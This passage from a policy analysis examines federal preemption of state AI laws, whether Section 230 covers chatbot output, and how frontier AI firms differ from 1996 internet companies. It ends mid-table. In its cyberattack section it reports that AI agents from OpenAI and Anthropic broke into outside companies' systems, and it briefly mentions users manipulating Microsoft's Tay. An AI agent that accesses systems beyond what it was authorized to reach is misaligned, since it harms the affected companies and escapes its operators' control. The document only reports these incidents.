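That day, three other House members, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs, a California Democrat, calling the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". None of these proposals had become law by early December. Bills that have not passed expire when this Congress ends in early January, so the new House will have to reintroduce any it wants to keep.

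### Cruz's case for a light national policy

Cruz argues that America regulated the internet lightly under President Clinton while Europe regulated it heavily. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the American choice "was critical and benefited America massively". He thinks the same choice will decide who leads in AI, with China now the main rival. He expects Democratic states such as California and Colorado to write harmful rules, and their attorneys general to sue start-ups aggressively. He says that if small companies can't survive, the largest ones will take over the market. House Speaker Mike Johnson cited national security as a reason to keep 50 states from "hyper-regulating AI".

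The 1990s are a better precedent for federal restraint than for a ban on state laws. Congress preempted states only on particular subjects, such as liability for users' posts and taxes on internet access. The industry grew while states remained free to pass most kinds of internet law.

Cruz could reply that states are much more active on AI. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment survey of past technologies, cites a count of 107 laws directly about AI that 41 states passed in 2024 alone. But most of these laws were narrow, so their number is a poor measure of what they cost developers. For example, 22 states banned the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or other sexual images without consent, and 16 set up bodies to study AI.

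Cruz's argument about cost is stronger for frontier AI. A developer trains one model and offers it everywhere, so it can't easily make a different one for each state. Fu and Phillips-Robins thought broad preemption was unnecessary, but they agreed that model development is a national industry and thought the case for federal rules was strongest there. The federal government also has more relevant expertise than most states.

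However, state laws can differ without conflicting. If one state requires incident reports within 72 hours and another allows longer, a company can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. But if one state required a model to refuse certain medical questions and another prohibited the refusal, the company would need two versions. State laws on frontier safety have mostly differed without conflicting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments through June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals had failed and that modest ones, close to what companies already did, had become law. Fifty conflicting sets of state rules are still mainly a prediction, though Congress could reasonably want to prevent them.

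The frontier safety laws in California and New York put their heaviest duties on large companies. Some other state laws are a bigger threat to start-ups. California's AB 2013 requires developers of every size to publish summaries of their training data. The June draft's sponsors cited this as a reason to preempt the law.

Cruz also had trouble showing which laws his moratorium would spare. He said it would not affect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers from AI imitations of their voices, because that law applied generally. But Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, thought the moratorium's broad definitions put the act at risk.

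By September 2026, Cruz was considering much stricter federal rules. According to Stan, the Senate bill he was negotiating would require developers to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and would let the government block the release of some it judged unsafe. A company could challenge a decision to block a release in federal court. The senators were still arguing about how much power to give the government and who would run the safety tests.

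A power to block releases is closer to the prior approval that Cruz criticizes in Europe than to anything in the 1997 Framework. He may not see a contradiction, because he has said the talks are about biological and nuclear threats. Someone can want light regulation for most AI and strict rules for a few extreme dangers, but defending that position requires an argument about those dangers, which the internet's success in the 1990s doesn't provide.

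### Carson's "meta-law"

Brad Carson gave the critics' most developed version of this history in his testimony of March 18, 2026. He calls Section 230 a "meta-law", a law that decides who will govern an industry rather than how. He argues that "the first meta-law often becomes the last major law" because it determines who has the power to resist later corrections.

His argument does not depend on who made the original mistake. Some critics think Congress needed only the provision that protects good-faith moderation, and should have left the rest to the courts. Others think the statute was reasonable until *Zeran* extended it to companies that knew about harmful posts. Carson says the result was the same either way, and he describes two kinds of stagnation that followed:

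- Courts stopped developing the law. Because judges dismissed claims under Section 230, they had few chances to decide what a platform owes to the people it harms.
- Legislatures stopped too. Federal law overrode state efforts before anyone could test them, and Congress could not build a new system without first agreeing to remove the old one.

Carson expects that preempting state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules would cause both problems again, and faster. Blackburn reached a similar conclusion from the right in 2025, when she said Congress had "proven incapable" of passing laws to protect people online and so should not stop the states from doing so.

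Neither of them opposes federal law as such. Carson would accept preemption if Congress gave something in return, and suggests three possibilities. Agencies could set liability standards for different levels of risk and update them. The government could favor companies that pass independent safety audits. Developers could have to carry insurance that costs more as their systems become riskier. None of these requires Congress to predict what AI will look like in ten years.

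Schonander and MacCarthy see the history as a reason for Congress to pass an AI law. They also blame the liability exemption for some of the harm platforms did. Bullock, writing for the legal research group LawAI, also wanted a federal law like the June draft, but with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

The record supports Carson on legislatures, since Congress has significantly narrowed Section 230 only once in 30 years. Courts, however, have slowly developed law on platforms' liability for harm through cases such as *Roommates.com* and *Lemmon v. Snap*, and in 2026 juries held Meta liable under state law. Carson therefore overstates the effect on courts when he says they never developed such law.

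Carson's general rule also holds less well outside the internet. In 1958 Congress created a federal aviation agency to replace state rules with uniform ones, and 20 years later it substantially changed airline regulation. It also repeatedly expanded the powers of the Food and Drug Administration during the twentieth century and added express preemption of state law. A federal agency oversaw each of these fields, while Section 230 gave no agency the job of adjusting the protection as the industry changed. Carson's warning therefore applies best to laws that preempt the states without putting a federal agency in charge. The 2025 moratorium fit that description well, but the 2026 House bills fit it less well.

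### Is barring state law a second Section 230?

Like Section 230, the 2025 moratorium would have displaced state law without putting a comparable federal duty on companies, and it would have given the industry a legal advantage to defend when Congress returned to the subject.

Section 230 and the moratorium differ in how they affect injured people, because Section 230 can defeat claims under ordinary law that the moratorium would often have allowed. But the moratorium could have been the greater obstacle for a state trying to prevent an injury. Section 230 leaves states some room to regulate how platforms design their services, as New Mexico's case against Meta suggests, although Meta plans to appeal. Under the moratorium, a state could not have enforced a rule requiring developers to test frontier models before release. So calling preemption "a new Section 230" is misleading about its effect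 on lawsuits but fairly accurate about its effect on states' power to make new rules.

### What Congress usually does

Fu and Phillips-Robins found that when Congress preempted state laws on earlier technologies, it usually supplied a federal rule and rarely took over a whole policy area. Major preemption laws have also tended to be bipartisan, because they drew support from both people who wanted regulation and companies that feared many state rules more than a single federal one.

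- **Food labels.** In the late 1980s many states were considering their own nutrition labels, and manufacturers asked Congress for a national standard. Congress wrote strict rules that states could enforce but not change.
- **Car emissions.** California set the first limits in the early 1960s. Carmakers asked for national standards only after New York, Pennsylvania and others began considering their own. In 1967 Congress preempted the states but let California seek permission to keep separate rules.
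- **Genetically modified food.** Vermont passed a labeling law in 2014. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a law that replaced it with a far weaker federal standard.

The Vermont case shows that a federal replacement can offer little to the state law's supporters. Fu and Phillips-Robins think Congress had good reason to act in that case, since experts broadly agreed that the food was safe and many thought the labels would confuse shoppers. AI is different because many experts take its severe risks seriously.

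Their survey also contains an example that helps Cruz. In 1978 Congress reduced federal regulation of airlines and barred states from regulating their rates, routes and services. It preempted the states to protect a free market, much as Cruz wants to do. But the federal government kept regulating aircraft safety. The law is a reasonable precedent for stopping states from setting the price of AI services, but a poor one for leaving safety tests to the companies.

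Compared with these cases, 1990s internet policy looks unusual because Section 230 and the ban on internet access taxes both displaced state law without setting up a federal regulator. Congress seldom does this, but Cruz and Carson both draw their lessons from it, though they disagree about how it turned out.

The survey describes what Congress has done, which it acknowledges may not be what Congress should have done. It also dates from September 2025, before California, New York and Illinois had enacted their frontier safety laws. According to the survey, the best time to preempt state laws is after conflicting ones have begun to multiply but before they become deeply entrenched. Late 2026 is closer to that point, although the three laws have more similarities than conflicts.

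The authors were confident that Congress could respond quickly if one state went too far. Its response to the Vermont law supports their view, but Congress had two years' warning before that law took effect. Members of Congress have argued about preempting state AI laws for 18 months without passing anything.

### Comparing the House proposals

The June draft, the July bill and the November proposals would all replace some state rules with federal ones, so they are closer to Congress's usual practice than the moratorium was.

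| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | November proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Safety plans, incident reports, audits, outside verification, whistleblower protection | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits, outside verification for the largest developers | SAFE AI outline: safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks |
| State powers displaced | Laws that specifically regulate AI model development | New duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits, verification and incident reports | Weaker rules only |
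| Expiry of preemption | After three years | None in the sponsors' summary | None in the SAFE AI announcement |

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its duties increase in three tiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and disclose critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, must hire a government-licensed organization to judge whether its precautions are adequate. The June draft would have required every large developer to do this.

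The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, defined partly as one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A final order would last 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

The federal duties in the June draft answer the complaint that it preempts state laws without offering protection in return. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said the draft gave up state protections "for nothing in return", which went too far. Her other description, that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", was fairer.

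The sponsors said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois safety laws. The Washington Examiner reported that the draft would not override those laws, but the law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that it could. "Federalize" probably means that similar requirements would continue under federal law, but states could no longer strengthen them.

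**Preserving ordinary law** answers Carson's complaint about courts. The June draft would have kept product liability and other common-law claims, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Under the July summary, generally applicable laws would stay in force, along with state rules for companies that use AI and laws protecting children. Judges could still decide what developers owe people they injure, whereas Section 230 often prevented them from doing so for platforms.

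The sunset clause in the June draft was meant to prevent the legislative stagnation that Carson describes. States would regain their powers after three years unless Congress acted, which the sponsors said would force Congress to "remain engaged". The ban on internet access taxes was also set to expire unless Congress acted, but Congress kept renewing it.

By July the sponsors had narrowed preemption to subjects the bill regulates, and their summary no longer mentioned an expiry date. A narrower ban does less damage if it is a mistake, but it is no easier to repeal.

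The new Commerce Department official who sets the minimum requirements for safety frameworks could also revise them, which deals with part of that problem. But according to the summary, the official could raise but not lower the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to lower the computing threshold.

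**State enforcement** is modeled on food labeling rules. State attorneys general could sue developers that broke the federal rules, which the June draft's sponsors said would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". The July bill's text, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), limits this power. If the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would stop until the federal case ended, and could resume only if a court dismissed the federal claim without a binding decision. A federal administration could therefore take over a strong state case and settle it cheaply.

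The order in which a law's parts take effect also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that preemption can start quickly, whereas qualified outside assessors and methods for testing models take years to develop. Under the July bill, very large developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the government licensed the first one able to take the work. Suppose Congress passed the bill on January 1, and the government met its 180-day deadline for licensing rules and issued the first license on October 1. The verification duty might not begin until 21 months after passage. If preemption began on the first day, states could not require verification themselves in the meantime.

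The bill's sponsors also dropped the June draft's protections for employees who speak up, as the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, so an employee could report a dangerous incident and then be fired for it. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. That is slightly too strong, because the bill would let any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially.

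Floor preemption is the most direct answer to Carson, since a weak federal law would no longer prevent a state from passing a better one. It does much less for Cruz, because developers might still face many different state requirements on top of the national minimum, and the strictest large state could in practice set the rule for everyone.

Courts would also have to decide which state laws count as more protective. This would be easy if a state required incident reports within 24 hours instead of 72. But if a state made developers publish test results that federal law let them withhold for security reasons, the decision would be hard, because publication might help the public judge a model and also help someone misuse it.

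Car emissions law offers a possible compromise between barring stricter state AI laws and letting every state pass them. Fu and Phillips-Robins write that carmakers adapted to California's standard and a national one, but not to more. Congress could similarly let one state with relevant expertise seek permission to set stricter rules for frontier developers. Cruz would object, probably because California is the obvious candidate.

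## Does Section 230 cover what an AI system writes?

Several of the preemption bills would preserve ordinary lawsuits against AI developers, but that helps injured people only if Section 230 doesn't block them. Congress wrote the section for services that carried messages from one person to another. Whether it also covers a chatbot's answer depends mainly on who counts as the "information content provider."

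In the earlier example, a woman asked a company's health chatbot whether she could take two medicines together, got the wrong answer and ended up in hospital. If she sued, the company would have to satisfy all three parts of the Section 230 test.

An online chatbot almost certainly meets the first part, because it is an interactive computer service. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) notes that a model running offline on someone's phone might not be one, though a developer could probably make it qualify by having it look up something trivial online. On the second part, the company would argue that her claim treats it as the publisher of the chatbot's words, and she would argue that it sold an unsafe product.

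The company's biggest problem is the third part, which requires that someone else provided the information. The woman typed a question but gave no medical advice. The model composed the answer, but *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) points out that a model is not a legal person. That leaves the company that trained it as the provider. Under the statute, a company counts as a provider even if it is responsible only "in part" for creating the information, so this one would probably have no protection.

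The company's best reply is that the model learned from text other people wrote, but models mostly generate new sentences instead of copying old ones. Henderson and colleagues place models on a spectrum between a search engine, which Section 230 usually protects, and a writer, whom it does not protect.

### Four versions of one accusation

The dentist falsely accused of reusing needles could meet the accusation in several forms:

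| What happens | Who supplied the accusation | Does Section 230 protect the company? |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine quotes a patient's false review | The patient | Yes |
| An AI summary repeats the review in new words | The patient | Probably, if the summary is accurate |
| A chatbot makes the accusation although no source does | The company's model | Probably not |
| A patient has a chatbot write the review, then posts it on a message board | The patient, perhaps with the chatbot's developer | Yes for the board, unclear for the developer |

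The Sixth Circuit settled the question of automated quotation for its region in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), which protected the snippets that Google automatically shows under its search results. But a court might refuse to protect a system that quotes text in a way that makes it dangerous. Henderson and colleagues describe a system that was asked what to do during a seizure and answered with a medical website's list of things not to do, presented as advice to follow.

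A summary is harder to classify because it can mix accurate paraphrase with invention. A court might have to go through it sentence by sentence and protect the company only for claims that appear in the sources.

In the fourth version, whether Section 230 protects the developer probably depends on the prompt. If the patient typed the accusation and asked only for better grammar, he supplied the harmful part. If he asked for "a bad review" and the model generated the claim about the needles, the developer contributed much more. The board is protected in both cases, unless it also supplied the writing tool.

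### What American courts have decided

In *Bouck v. Meta*, victims of a scam alleged that Meta's own AI tools had produced the text and images of the Facebook and Instagram ads that scammers used to promote a Chinese penny stock. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court for Northern California rejected Meta's Section 230 defense at that stage of the case on March 24, 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026). He gave the example of scammers who ask for an ad promising huge returns and get back a new line about no longer living paycheck to paycheck. He reasoned that the scammers did not write that line and that "it was all Meta".

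Seeborg decided a similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, the same day. The plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified scam ads. Seeborg held that Section 230 protected Meta there because the targeting tools were "content neutral on their own", according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*.

The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter object that an AI writing tool also works the same way whether or not its user is honest. They add that Seeborg could have denied Meta protection by finding that it had contributed to the ads, without treating it as their creator. A creator can be liable for false advertising even if it did not intend to deceive anyone, whereas someone who only helped is usually liable only if they knew about the fraud. This distinction affects Meta's liability after it loses protection, but Section 230 would not cover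 Meta in either role.

*Bouck* is a limited precedent. Seeborg assumed the allegations were true, and his ruling does not bind other courts. He later dismissed the case because federal securities law preempted the claims, according to Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026).

The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) found that most chatbot cases have centered on questions other than Section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely connected him with embezzlement from a gun rights group. The judge refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 (Brown and Hummel, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*, 2024). She ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, finding that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable reader would take the answer as fact, and that OpenAI's work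 to reduce such errors showed it had not been negligent. According to Tran, OpenAI chose not to invoke Section 230.

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has done better so far against Google, whose Bard chatbot allegedly accused him of sexual assault. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let his case continue under ordinary defamation law, according to Claims Journal (2026). His lawyer had argued in *Defamation by chatbot* (Baughman, 2026) that Section 230 does not protect chatbots.

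Two cases concern teenagers who died by suicide. In the first, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, and Google after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The companies argued that the chatbot's output was free speech, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025). In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She wrote that the companies "fail to articulate" why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to Futurism. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed her reasoning.

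Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had helped their son plan his death (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI denied responsibility and invoked Section 230, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. By early December 2026, apparently no court had ruled on that defense.

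Tran wrote in April 2026 that nobody had materially raised Section 230 in a case about AI-generated text. That claim is too strong given *Raine* and *Bouck*, but she explains well why AI companies seldom rely on Section 230. They want courts to treat a model's output both as speech, which the First Amendment protects, and as speech that somebody else provided, which Section 230 protects. A company that argues for both risks having a judge reject both, and it has little reason to take that risk if it can win on ordinary grounds.

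### The Munich ruling

A German court has gone further than these American ones. In January 2026 someone searched Google for the publisher Verlagshaus24 and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears with search results, began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It also connected the publisher with unrelated companies, which none of the cited web pages did. The first page listed did not mention the publisher.

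The publisher and one of its subsidiaries complained to Google by email on February 2. Google answered that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so they complained again through its online form. A search eight days later still produced a similar text.

On May 28 the Munich Regional Court I ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The judgment, LG München I (2026), gives three reasons for treating the overviews as Google's own statements:

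- They answered the question in their own words and structure, and even advised readers what to do.
- They contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, which the judges considered most important.
- The publishers could not have sued the source websites, because those sites had never made the claims.

Google argued that users know they should check an AI overview against its links. The judges replied that a self-contained false statement is unlawful even if readers could disprove it by reading further, as German courts had long held about newspaper front pages. Because the overviews were Google's own statements, the Digital Services Act's protection for hosting other people's material did not apply.

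Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary and the theory of liability unusual. But the ruling is only a preliminary order to stop, which does not require proof of fault under German law, and it awards no damages. The judges left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because these publishers had complained. They said that once Google receives a complaint, it has to compare the overview with its sources, even if the error is not obvious. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives a fuller account of the reasoning.

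Google plans to appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). It says its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026)). That defense is reasonable when a summary is accurate, but the worst claims here did not appear on any of the cited pages.

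Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results. It reasoned that users see such summaries as drawn from other people's websites. The law firm Grünecker prefers that approach in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) because it preserves the usual distinction between providing content and passing it on. The two courts applied different laws, so both rulings could stand.

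An American court could also find that Google provided the invented claims "in part" and deny it Section 230 protection. But the publishers would then generally have to prove that Google was at fault, which Walters could not do against OpenAI.

### Proposals for and against a shield

Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, say it does not cover what a chatbot generates, though both usually favor a broad reading of the section. In Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, Cox says that when ChatGPT creates illegal content, "Section 230 will not be a defense". Brad Carson agrees with them about generated content. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point during the argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, saying that AI that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond choosing or analyzing other people's content.

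The R Street Institute argues that generative AI innovation would be "decimated" without Section 230's protection. The earlier evidence on legal costs partly supports this, since defending a libel suit could bankrupt a small AI company even if it won. But AI companies have grown extremely fast while most lawyers doubted that Section 230 covered them, so the industry as a whole does not seem to need full protection.

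Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, argued in 2023 that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT. She now considers developers at least partial creators of what their chatbots generate, which means Section 230 does not protect them, and she wants a new immunity designed for AI. She thinks it is hard to justify holding a company liable when it has taken reasonable precautions and a user deliberately gets around them. Making immunity depend on such precautions, which Section 230 does not do, would reward safety work.

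Applying Section 230 to AI could penalize safety work. Developers often make models safer by hiring people to write good answers and rate bad ones. Henderson and colleagues point out that the more a company shapes a model this way, the more its output looks like the company's own speech. Ratings from ordinary users look more like third-party content, but relying on them can be dangerous. Users of Microsoft's Tay chatbot, for example, manipulated it into producing large amounts of harmful speech. A company might therefore have more legal protection with a less safe model, an incentive like the one Prodigy faced.

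This incentive to skip tuning is probably weak so far, because Section 230 is also unlikely to protect what an untuned model invents. Under ordinary negligence law, as in *Walters*, safety work helps a company defend itself. The incentive would grow if courts began protecting models that mostly repeat third-party text.

Henderson and colleagues oppose both broad immunity and broad liability. They acknowledge that too much liability has its own risks. The easiest way to avoid libel suits would be to train a model to say only nice things about people, which would hide real misconduct.

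In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would deny generative AI all Section 230 protection. *Reason* objects that some companies, especially small ones, would withdraw useful tools, and prefers to let courts work out the details. The bill would probably change little for accusations that an AI system invents, since Section 230 already seems not to cover them. It could matter more for accurate summaries, for which companies now have a respectable Section 230 defense.

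The White House's March 2026 framework recommends that states not hold AI developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". Tran observes that such a rule would provide much of Section 230's protection without anyone having to decide whether the section covers AI.

The protection it would give depends on what counts as a third party's unlawful use. The hospitalized woman broke no law by asking about her medicines, so her claim should survive. The recommendation fits a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University much better. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that a widow alleges ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and that OpenAI replies it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn. She could answer that she is suing over OpenAI's own design decisions, and a court would have to draw a line between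 those decisions and the gunman's conduct.

Tran expects this uncertainty to affect state legislatures first. A law like California's SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to have crisis-prevention protocols, would probably survive because compliance depends on whether the company has them. A broader duty to monitor how people use a model would be easier to challenge as making companies liable for users' behavior, so states might avoid imposing one.

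Texas already has a limited safe harbor in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act does not hold a company liable for someone else's prohibited use of its system, or for a violation of its own that it discovered through adversarial testing. These defenses apply only to the act's own penalties, so they do not stop an injured person from bringing an ordinary lawsuit.

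### Cyberattacks and AI agents

Almost all of these disputes are about harmful words. Frontier safety frameworks deal mostly with other dangers, such as a model that helps someone attack a power grid or an AI agent that breaks into a computer system on its own.

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to write malicious software that shuts down a hospital's computers. Section 230 would not protect the model's developer from federal criminal charges, and it probably would not cover code the developer's own model wrote. The hospital could still find it very hard to prove that the developer had aided the crime. Henderson and colleagues compare such cases with *Rice v. Paladin*, in which a court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded that it intended to help criminals, and an AI developer is very unlikely to make that concession. General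 knowledge that a model sometimes gives dangerous help would probably not be enough to prove that the developer aided the crime.

The hospital might do better with a claim that the developer carelessly released an unsafe product, as *Garcia* suggests. A court would then have to decide what precautions a reasonable developer takes, including how thoroughly it tests a model for hacking ability, and Section 230 contains no standard for that. Section 230 also doesn't prevent a state from requiring such tests before release, because requiring a company to test its own model does not treat it as the publisher of someone else's information.

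Section 230 has even less to do with an agent's own actions. Techdirt reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three companies during security tests. A company in that position is complaining about a break-in rather than about anything published. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that under the federal hacking law, a person, not the AI tool, is the one who gains access. That person might be the developer, the customer who deployed the agent or the employee who gave it the task, and courts will have to choose among them under hacking and negligence law.

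## How does frontier AI differ from the internet industry of 1996?

Even if Section 230 does not cover what a model writes, Congress might learn from its history how to treat a young industry. That depends on how closely AI developers in late 2026 resemble the internet companies of 1996. AI developers are far richer, a frontier model costs far more to build than a website did, and some of the harms AI could cause would be sudden. Some of these differences strengthen the case for regulatory restraint, and others weaken it.

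### Checking the 7% figure

Carson told the Senate that 7% of Americans had internet access in 1996 but gave no source, and most surveys from the time found a higher share. Pew Research Center's *News Attracts Most Internet Users* (1996) reports that 14% of the public went online from home, work or school in June 1995, and 22% in September 1996. Pew Research Center's *The Internet Circa 1998* (2007) reports 23% of adults in 1996 and 41% in 1998.

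Estimates of how many people were online depend on what counts as access. NNI, a market research group, collected estimates that ranged from 7 million people using the internet at home to 50 million adults with some kind of access. Carson's 7% would be about 19 million people, which is within that range. Pew's figures also include people who used a service like America Online (AOL) without visiting the Web. In 1995, 21% of online users had tried the Web, but 73% had by October 1996. The share of the public using the Web therefore rose from about 3% to about 16% in 16 months. Carson's figure may have been right for the Web at some point during those months, but it is too low for internet use in 1996.

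The correction hardly affects his argument. Congress passed Section 230 in the middle of that jump, when nobody could have known what the Web would become.

### Size and money

The early surveys counted Americans and AI companies count users worldwide, so this comparison is rough:

| | 1996 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | About 22% of the American public online | 1.2 billion people a week at OpenAI alone |
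| Revenue of leading companies | AOL: about $1.1 billion a year | Anthropic: $17 billion a quarter. OpenAI: $10 billion a quarter |
| Money needed to enter | Little for a website | Billions for a frontier model, far less for a product built on one |
| Concentration | 29% of online users subscribed to AOL, 7% to CompuServe, 6% to Prodigy | A few frontier developers, many companies building on their models |
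| Regulatory staff | About 2,000 at the FCC, mostly for telephones and broadcasting. No agency for websites | No federal agency for frontier models. New York's AI office announced its first full-time hire in September |

Anthropic's quarterly revenue was only $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's third-quarter figure comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The two companies' figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). By any accounting, though, both companies are far bigger than AOL was. Anthropic's revenue is about 30 times AOL's, even after doubling AOL's to adjust for inflation.

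Carson warns against giving immunity to an infant industry, but frontier AI is no longer an infant industry. In size it is closer to the social media companies of the 2010s, which Congress found hard to regulate. That weakens the claim that rules would stop the industry before it could grow, and suggests that the period when regulating it is easy may already be ending.

Supporters of restraint can answer that large companies may still be fragile. OpenAI's operating loss grew to $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to a Chinese news report by 孙 (2026), *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, and only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay. Such a company depends on investors, who may dislike legal risk. But OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so unsettled liability and new state safety laws have not deterred investors.

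The thin staffing is a reason both to be cautious about writing rules and to start hiring early. An agency with few experts is likely to write poor rules, but hiring takes years, so a government that waits for a crisis will not have enough experts when one comes. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that thousands of scientists now work at the Food and Drug Administration, which built up its authority gradually over the twentieth century.

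### Three kinds of AI company

"The AI industry" covers at least three businesses, and the 1990s are a better guide to some of them than to others.

Frontier developers have no close counterpart among the websites of 1996. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe a business with high up-front costs for research and data centers and low costs for serving each additional customer. A developer can also sell many products based on the same model. These conditions favor large companies.

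Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. A newcomer would not have to match these sums, because they cover many years and a huge number of customers. But Anthropic says computing power costs significantly more on short-term contracts than on multi-year ones, so a newcomer without long-term contracts would probably pay the higher price.

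**Companies that build on these models** look much more like the internet start-ups of the 1990s. They need little capital because they can rent a model and pay by usage. Cruz's argument for light-touch regulation is strongest for these companies.

AI start-ups also depend on their suppliers, as internet providers once depended on telephone companies. A frontier developer that sells a start-up access to its model may also sell a competing product. The FCC made telephone companies treat competing internet providers fairly, but no American rule requires the same of AI developers. The comparison is limited because a start-up can choose among several models, while most households had one local phone company. Still, anyone who cites the 1990s in support of AI start-ups should take into account that the government regulated the telephone companies internet providers relied on.

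Open-weight developers publish their models for anyone to download. These models put pressure on prices, and one person quoted in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) thought some were as good as the expensive ones. Advocates of regulatory restraint can cite this competition, but a mistake in published weights would be permanent, which is an argument for testing before release.

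### Could the leaders change?

The leading internet companies of 1996 did not keep their positions. Pew found that AOL's share of online users rose from 20% to 29% in about 16 months, while CompuServe's fell from 14% to 7% and Prodigy's from 15% to 6%. AOL later lost its lead too. A law written around those three companies would soon have targeted the wrong companies.

Frontier AI also shows signs of competition. Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to data cited by Axios. Price cuts and contract discounts then reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

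Customers can also leave an AI company more easily than a social network. Appel points out that social media connects users to one another, while a chatbot is usually used by one person at a time. People can switch chatbots without persuading their friends to switch too, so the network effects that helped concentrate social media should be weaker. Chatbots do learn their users' preferences, which gives people some reason to stay.

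This difference favors restraint, since competition may correct some problems without new law. But the cost of computing could leave only a few developers at the frontier, and competition does little to protect people outside the market, such as the victims of a cyberattack carried out with someone else's AI model.

### What three years might span

The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours.

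The June 2026 House draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, that period would contain 36 ÷ 3.6 = 10 doublings, and 2 multiplied by itself ten times is 1,024. The result is very sensitive to the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Growth in three years | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
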